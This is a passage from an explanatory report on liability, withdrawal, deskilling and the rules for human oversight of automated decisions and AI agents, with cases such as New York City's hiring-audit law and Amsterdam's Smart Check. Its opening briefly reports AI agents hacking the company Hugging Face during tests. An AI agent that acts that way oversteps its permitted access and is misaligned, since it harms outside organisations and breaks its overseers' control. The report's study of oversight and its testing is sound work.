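OpenAI found the breach during a search of its past tests, which it began after its agents hacked the American technology company Hugging Face. It said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search and had informed over 100 organisations of incidents. A distributor that rents an agent from a vendor may lack the records or money for such a search. It would also have a reason not to look, since anything it found might lead to a claim against it. The Australian government is considering whether to require companies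 to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome a requirement.

### Why liability may not reach the victim

These cases show that organisations can be held responsible for automated decisions. The law is most settled for deployers, which can't avoid responsibility by blaming a chatbot or an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. Vendors' responsibility is still contested. In the EU, a company that produces scores can have duties of its own, while in the United States much may depend on the Workday case. For AI agents, the dispute is over how much a company owes when an agent does something nobody intended, and how much of that its vendor should pay. A court can order compensation without resolving Matthias's responsibility gap.

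Liability gives a company a reason to check its AI agent's work only if someone brings a case, and that usually requires a victim who knows about the mistake. In the earlier example, the distributor had reason to pay £1,000 for checking because each of its agent's four mistakes would cost it £150 plus £200 in compensation, a total of £1,400. If only one affected customer in four notices, the average compensation falls to £50 per mistake, the four mistakes cost £800, and the distributor saves money by not checking. Checking saves it money only if more than half of the affected customers notice.

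A wrong ranking by hiring software is harder to notice than a miscounted delivery of crates, because the applicant sees only a rejection, which looks the same as a fair one. In the Workday case, a court had to authorise a notice telling people aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since September 2020 that they might be affected. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement by the applicants' lawyers, gives the deadline for joining as 7 March 2026, by which time some of the rejections were more than five years old.

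The GDPR is meant to address this by requiring organisations to tell people when they make decisions covered by Article 22. But an organisation that believes its human review takes it outside Article 22, as Uber did, will see no need to tell them. People whose cases received only a symbolic review are therefore among the least likely to find out, even though they have the greatest need to know.

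## Whether an organisation can take decisions back

A court or regulator can order an organisation to stop using an AI system, but people then have to make the decisions it was making. A housing office that switches off its scoring model will still receive applications. Whether its staff can handle them depends on how the office's staffing, records and contracts changed while the model was in use.

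### What makes withdrawal hard

Staff who stop doing a task may get worse at it, which is known as deskilling. Regular practice might prevent this. Losing staff is a separate problem, because those who remain may be as skilled as ever. An office with 100 caseworkers that loses 10% of them each year and hires no replacements will have 59 after five years and 35 after ten. To avoid this, it would have to keep recruiting people for work that an AI system already does.

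The records an organisation keeps also change. Suppose caseworkers used to write a paragraph about why they believed an applicant's explanation, but the new system stores only a score and a code. A caseworker who takes over the file five years later can see that the applicant scored 0.7, but not what anyone learned about her.

A vendor may hold the organisation's data or own the model. An organisation that cancels could lose its past cases if the contract doesn't require the vendor to hand them over in a usable form. The vendor can also withdraw the product before the organisation decides to cancel. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 government systems that agencies had paused, cancelled or banned. Problems such as procurement and ownership contributed to six of these decisions, and in three cases a company withdrew its product. Clearview AI, for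 example, stopped offering facial recognition in Canada during an investigation by privacy regulators, so the police there could no longer use it.

Competition can also make it expensive to take decisions back from AI, as it would for the retailer in the earlier example, whose suppliers' agents expect a reply within seconds. Gartner (2026) expects AI to disrupt this kind of work first, because timing matters and many steps need approval. Public agencies face much less of this pressure, since benefit claimants can't switch to a faster department.

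### Doctors' skills before and after AI

The best evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The *International AI Safety Report* cites *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) on this subject.

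Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021 in a trial. The equipment then switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

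When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This rate was higher than on days without AI in the same months, but lower than before the doctors had AI. If having AI on some days makes doctors worse on the others, a trial that compares days with and without AI could exaggerate the benefit.

The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, however. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The fall in detection rates remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the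 start also had the largest falls, which may be partly chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

Even if AI did cause it, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill, because they still had AI on other days. To find out what happens once the AI has gone, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

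| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Results after AI was removed did not differ significantly from those before it was introduced in either group. This suggests that any harm in Poland may have been temporary, but the two studies don't clearly conflict. The experienced Norwegian doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, a range that overlaps with the Polish estimate. In addition, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

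Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors maintained their detection rates without AI, although they may have been improving with experience anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. These studies don't establish that a few months of AI use reliably makes doctors worse. They also provide little evidence about the effects of a decade of use, or about people who join after AI is introduced and never learn to work without it.

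Aviation has relied on automation for much longer, and Fortune (2025) mentions evidence that pilots have relied on it too much, at the expense of safety. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, but they had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. If office work is similar, a planner who takes over from a program may remember how to place an order but struggle to work out which orders the network needs.

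### When many organisations use the same model

An organisation that can't make its own decisions might get help from others, unless they depend on the same system. Sharing a system also means that its mistakes fall on the same people. Suppose 1,000 people who deserve a loan each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders' errors are independent, all three will refuse one person on average (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 100 people if the lenders share one model.

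| Wrong refusals received | People, if errors are independent | People, if lenders share a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

Each lender makes 100 mistakes in both cases, so an auditor who examined one lender at a time would see no difference. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. In this example the result is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100.

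In experiments on credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Results were mixed for models built from one general-purpose model. In the image tests, the failures of these models overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. A shared component is therefore a reason to test for shared errors, but it doesn't prove that they exist. Buying from a different vendor doesn't rule them out either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. A backup model may therefore fail in the same cases as the first one.

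*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in real decisions. It used records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% for all ten. The models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications on average, so if the recommendations had been independent and equally strict, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

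That calculation is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, and some of the 4% may have been poor candidates for every job they chose. But when the researchers simulated applications to every position, every applicant got a recommendation from at least one model. Applicants would have to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

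In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared algorithm doesn't increase the number of people without jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will miss out however the employers rank them. When one firm hires the top candidate, the next can hire the runner-up. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when results depend on a single algorithm.

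This answer works well for jobs but less well for loans or benefits, where approving one person doesn't have to mean refusing another. In the lending example, 999 people can get a loan from at least one lender if errors are independent, but only 900 can if the lenders share a model. Hedden and Raghavan's argument is also little comfort to someone who would have found work under a different system.

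Firms that share an algorithm can also make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person, using either their own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. They prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose an algorithm that is slightly more accurate than their own evaluators, even though they would hire better people if neither used it.

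For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, while a shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the standard models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, one of the firms hires the best applicant 88.4% of the time with separate evaluators, but only 87.3% with the shared algorithm. If the algorithm ranks her last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second evaluator might have ranked her higher. The loss is small, and an algorithm that ranked her first 63% of the time would do better than the evaluators. In the hiring model of *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), sharing an algorithm poses no grave risk to overall welfare.

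The greater danger for an organisation may be that others need help at the same time. Neighbouring councils could lend caseworkers to a council whose benefits model fails, but if 50 councils receive the same faulty update, they will all need extra caseworkers in the same week.

### Systems that governments withdrew

Governments sometimes withdraw systems that are already in use. Of the 61 cases that Redden and colleagues found, 31 ended after an agency had started using the system, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive.

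Agencies' own doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19 (a decision could have several causes). Outside pressure was particularly common when the system was already in use. Of the 31 cancellations of systems in use, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge.

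These figures show that agencies can stop using a system, but not how often they manage to. The researchers looked for cancellations, so they didn't count agencies that wanted to stop using one and couldn't. They also relied on experts and public documents, so they would have missed systems that agencies dropped quietly.

How easily an agency can stop using a system also depends on what the system does. Policing and law accounted for 32 cases and the detection of benefit fraud for 12. Many of these systems added a check or a form of surveillance to existing work, so an agency could stop using them without replacing them. When Australia ended Robodebt's income averaging, for example, staff didn't have to take over the calculation. But an agency that switched off the system calculating everyone's weekly payments would have to replace it the same day.

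Agencies can also withdraw part of a system's authority, as Michigan did when it stopped using MiDAS for automated fraud findings. Testing a system before depending on it also helps. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside experts to review a predictive policing system during a trial, and their review informed the state's decision not to adopt it.

### Companies that changed their minds

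Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after something goes wrong. Demoting an agent could mean requiring human approval for its actions again. Digital Terminal's headline mentioned only decommissioning, which makes the prediction sound more drastic.

The forecast can come true only if at least 40% of enterprises adopt autonomous agents and then withdraw them. In Gartner's 2025 survey, only 15% of managers were considering fully autonomous agents. Either Gartner expects companies to adopt such agents very quickly and then regret it, or it is using a looser definition of autonomy in the forecast.

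Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. It described most of these projects as early experiments. Cancelling an experiment is usually easy because staff are still doing the work in the old way. Even if the forecast is right, the cancellations will therefore be weak evidence about whether companies can withdraw agents they depend on.

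Some companies have already brought back human staff. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had announced after introducing an automated phone system. The employees' union said calls were increasing, and the bank admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant. Klarna, a payments company, had said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again because focusing too much on cost had lowered quality.

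Both companies were in a good position to reverse their decisions. The bank acted within weeks, before its experienced staff had dispersed, and Klarna could recruit for work that many people can learn fairly quickly. Klarna also kept its AI assistant, so it needed people for only some of the work. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists would have to wait years for new ones. Companies may also reverse job cuts because the savings are disappointing. Gartner (2026), which sells advice on such decisions, argues that cutting staff may free up money but doesn't produce a return.

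### Testing whether staff could take over

Fallback capacity is an organisation's ability to keep making acceptable decisions without the AI system. For the most autonomous agents, Gartner recommends circuit breakers, which stop an agent when it crosses a set limit, and ways to undo its actions quickly. These controls limit the damage, but the organisation still needs fallback capacity to decide new cases while the agent is stopped.

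An organisation could test its fallback capacity by switching the system off on randomly chosen days, much as the Polish clinics did. It would measure how long staff took to start work and how many cases they decided, and have experts re-examine a sample to estimate how many they got wrong. Staff should work without the vendor's help, or the organisation won't learn whether they can get at the records themselves. If managers knew the date in advance, they could bring in retired colleagues for the day, which would make the results look better.

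Speed matters because unfinished work accumulates. Suppose a benefit office receives 1,000 claims a day and its AI system fails for ten working days. If staff can decide only 400 claims a day without the system, 6,000 people will be waiting when it returns. If the office can then decide 1,200 claims a day, the queue will shrink by 200 a day and take another 30 working days to clear. With enough trained staff to decide 700 claims a day during the failure, the office would have 3,000 people waiting and need 15 working days to clear the queue.

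If delays would hurt claimants too much, the office can keep the system running and have staff decide a random sample of the same claims without seeing its output. This would test their accuracy and keep them in practice, but it wouldn't show whether they could handle a full day's work. The office also doesn't need enough staff to match the system's speed. If 300 of the 1,000 daily claims are from people who can't afford food or rent, a team that can decide 400 a day is large enough for the urgent cases, provided it can identify them without the system.

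## Rules for oversight and whether they work

An organisation has little reason to run such tests unless somebody requires them, because they cost money now and the failure they prepare for may never happen. Most government rules on AI oversight require things such as a trained reviewer, a written assessment or a notice to the people affected, but they rarely require an organisation to show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

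### What the main rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

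Article 27 also requires public bodies and some companies to document a high-risk system's likely effects in an impact assessment before they first use it. Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by a decision can ask the deployer what part the system played in it and what the main reasons for it were.

Nobody knows yet how well organisations will comply. In July, the EU postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A developer may also conclude that its system isn't high-risk because it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence decisions, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

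Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. Systems at the two lower levels may make decisions on their own, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Canada therefore relies most on human review where mistakes do the most harm. The experiments on reviewers suggest that this review offers limited protection unless departments also test the reviewers.

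The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires much less. Central government departments must publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, as DWP did for its advances model. The standard doesn't require a bias test or a reviewer.

In the United States, a memorandum issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 governs federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI systems. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

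Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes that businesses had criticised the old law's impact assessments and risk-management duties. The new law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), although older discrimination laws still apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

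The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines human review in unusually demanding terms. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". But a deployer has to offer this review only after an adverse decision, if the person affected asks for it, and "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The law also has wide exemptions, including fraud prevention and most decisions by health insurers, so it might not have covered systems like MiDAS or nH Predict. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement, assuming the work would take one employee two days a week.

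| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Start | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Design for oversight, trained overseers, impact assessments for some deployers | December 2027 or August 2028 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (member states decide how far to fine public bodies) |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Published impact assessment, human decision at the two higher levels | 2020 | Internal government measures |
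| UK transparency standard | Central government departments | Published record | 2024 | No legal penalty |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, appeals | April 2026 | Agency must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |
| Colorado's law | Developers and deployers | Notice, an account of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, human review on request | January 2027 | Attorney general can sue, usually after 60 days to correct the problem |

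### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides better evidence than any of these, because the city has enforced it since July 2023 and researchers have studied the results. The law covers software that plays a large part in choosing job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the software.

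The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search for audit reports and notices as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for shops or warehouses.

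The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer could therefore consider itself exempt if it gave an interview equal weight, even if another employer using the same product was covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. An organisation can avoid this rule, like Article 22 of the GDPR, by saying that people play a larger part in its decisions.

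Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Publishing a ratio that low could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which might cost the employer far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day for each violation. Employers with the most biased tools therefore have the strongest reason to keep their audits private.

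Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but that software doesn't always include a tool the law covers. Even the published audits could hide discrimination, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. If another 40 applicants in the earlier example didn't state their sex and none advanced, the audit would still report a ratio of 0.8. But if all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.57.

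The state comptroller then examined how the city enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls were misdirected. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but few applicants know that software scored them, and most of those who called may not have reached anyone who could help. The department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

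### How complete public registers are

Registers of government algorithms have a similar problem, because agencies usually decide what to list. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the UK's register contained only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government had said that departments must publish them. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024, including experiments, and found only about 5% of them in the national register.

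New York City also publishes a yearly list of its agencies' tools. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, and that a city spokesperson replied that the March list had documented a record number. The increase could reflect greater use or better reporting, and it doesn't show how many tools are missing from the list.

An auditor could estimate how complete a register is by making a second list of tools from another source, such as contracts. Suppose the register lists 100 tools, and the auditor finds 50 tools in a sample of contracts, but only 20 of those 50 are in the register. If the 50 are typical, the register holds about 40% of all the tools, so there are about 250 in total. This estimate would be too low if agencies are more likely to register tools they bought than tools they built.

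### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Officials in Amsterdam's welfare department thought they could detect fraud with a model and still protect applicants' rights. They followed much of the expert advice on responsible AI. Their model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each social assistance application to label it as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the label, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical newsletter article, adds that the city chose a model that people can interpret, left out sensitive characteristics and consulted outsiders.

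The city also tested the model for bias before using it on real applicants. The first version unfairly flagged migrants and men, so developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. The city then tried the revised model on live applications from April to July 2023.

The model was now biased in the opposite direction, unfairly flagging Dutch nationals and women. The Pulitzer Center, which supported journalists' investigation of the project, reports that the city found Smart Check was still neither fair nor effective. The city abandoned it and later gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

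Reweighting can have this effect because it changes how much the model relies on every characteristic, including those with little connection to the original bias. New applicants may also differ from the past cases on which the developers corrected the model. In a short trial, some of the difference between groups may be due to chance. For example, a model might wrongly flag 48 of 200 honest women and 36 of 200 honest men. Even if it were equally accurate for both groups, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven. A city therefore needs a long or large trial to detect small biases.

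Some people see the project as evidence that testing works. The city found the first bias before the model affected any applicant, and it ended the trial within months, whereas Michigan used MiDAS for almost two years. Others conclude that careful design wasn't enough, because the city spent much time and money and still produced an unfair system. A council representing benefit recipients had opposed the project before the trial began.

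Both conclusions are reasonable, but the trial is especially useful for judging rules that require an impact assessment before launch. Amsterdam had already found a bias and corrected it on past data, so an assessment at that point could well have approved the model. The city found the new bias only by measuring results on real applicants, and it could easily stop using the model because caseworkers could still choose whom to investigate. The trial doesn't show that those caseworkers are fairer than Smart Check, and the city would have to test their decisions in the same way to find out.

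### How to test the oversight itself

Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an organisation that has appointed a trained reviewer still has to measure how much the reviewer reduces harm before it can show that its oversight is effective.

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant some. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The method mostly takes staff time, since someone must invent plausible errors and remove any that reviewers miss before they affect a real person. It also gives imprecise results unless many errors are planted. If reviewers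 catch 30 of 50, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

Reviewers also need a realistic task. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's weak points and concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops didn't measure whether this approach catches more mistakes, but an organisation could test it by planting errors.

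A blind second decision uses real cases instead of invented ones. The organisation picks decisions at random and has another employee decide them without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's answer. American states already re-examine random samples of food-stamp cases, including refusals, so this is feasible on a large scale. If an office re-examines 400 files and finds that 5% were wrong, the error rate across all its files is probably between 3% and 7%. The check takes 200 hours at half an hour a file. The second employee can also be wrong, so a more senior person needs to settle disagreements.

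Preventing an AI agent's mistakes often takes less work than reviewing its decisions. In the supply chain simulations by Long and colleagues, capping agents' orders cut costs considerably. A cap is easy to set up, but it also blocks good decisions. A shop that caps orders at 200 crates will need a person to approve an order of 300 for a holiday weekend. The cap should also apply to the day's total, or the agent could exceed it by placing several smaller orders.

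An automatic stop suspends a system when its results look abnormal, which can limit the damage before staff find the cause. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, placed millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, too fast for staff to work out what was wrong. A benefit office that normally refuses about 100 of 1,000 claims a day could suspend its system whenever refusals passed 130. This would catch a faulty update on the first day, but not a rule that had been wrong from the start, as Robodebt's was, because the wrong refusals would already be part of the normal level.

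Stops can also do harm. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within days, amid concern that investors were rushing to sell before trading halted. An office that stops its system too readily will delay claims needlessly.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of a system or undoing what it did. Software teams do this routinely, which is good evidence that it works for records and settings, but it can't return a house that someone had to sell to pay a false debt. Rollback also depends on records, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short for a scheme like Robodebt, which ran for more than four years. Colorado's law requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years. Storing records for longer costs money and prolongs the risk that sensitive data will be stolen.

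Better notices help people find the errors that all these checks miss. Some of the evidence that wording matters comes from a study by Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli, who sent reminders to 35,050 Americans who had not claimed a tax credit. More people claimed when the letter was simpler. Claiming a credit is easier than appealing against a refusal, so the effect on appeals could be smaller. An office that improves its letters will also have to hear more appeals, including some against correct decisions. If each appeal costs £300, an increase from 500 to 1,000 appeals a year would cost an extra £150,000 a year.

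### The case against heavier rules

Critics of heavier rules argue that such rules delay useful systems, produce paperwork and leave decisions with people who may be worse at making them. Colorado's 2024 act drew complaints about its broad scope, the burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Applicants for those jobs may be no better off, because no law requires the employer to audit the people who assess them instead.

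Delaying a system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff leads to more wrong decisions. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 6% wrong, and a new system would get 4% wrong. Six months of checks before launch would mean 1,200 more wrong decisions. But if the system turned out to get 12% wrong and the office took two years to withdraw it, it would make 14,400 more wrong decisions than the staff would have. The checks would be worth the delay if they reliably caught such a system and the chance of getting one was above about 8%.

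The calculation changes if the checks are poor, because an impact assessment that nobody tests against real results could take six months and still approve the bad system. The office could do better than either choice by letting the new system decide a small random share of claims during those six months. This would let some claimants benefit immediately if the system were good, while limiting the harm to far fewer people if it were bad. The approach is better suited to reversible decisions than to decisions like jailing a defendant.

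The objection about paperwork is strongest for small organisations and minor decisions. Canada's impact levels partly address it by placing fewer requirements on a system that sorts routine requests than on one that can deprive someone of an income. Rules could also require fewer descriptions and more results, such as how many planted errors reviewers caught and how many decisions a second person reversed. A small employer might struggle to produce even these figures. Its vendor could test the software once for all customers, but only the employer can test whether its staff notice the software's errors.
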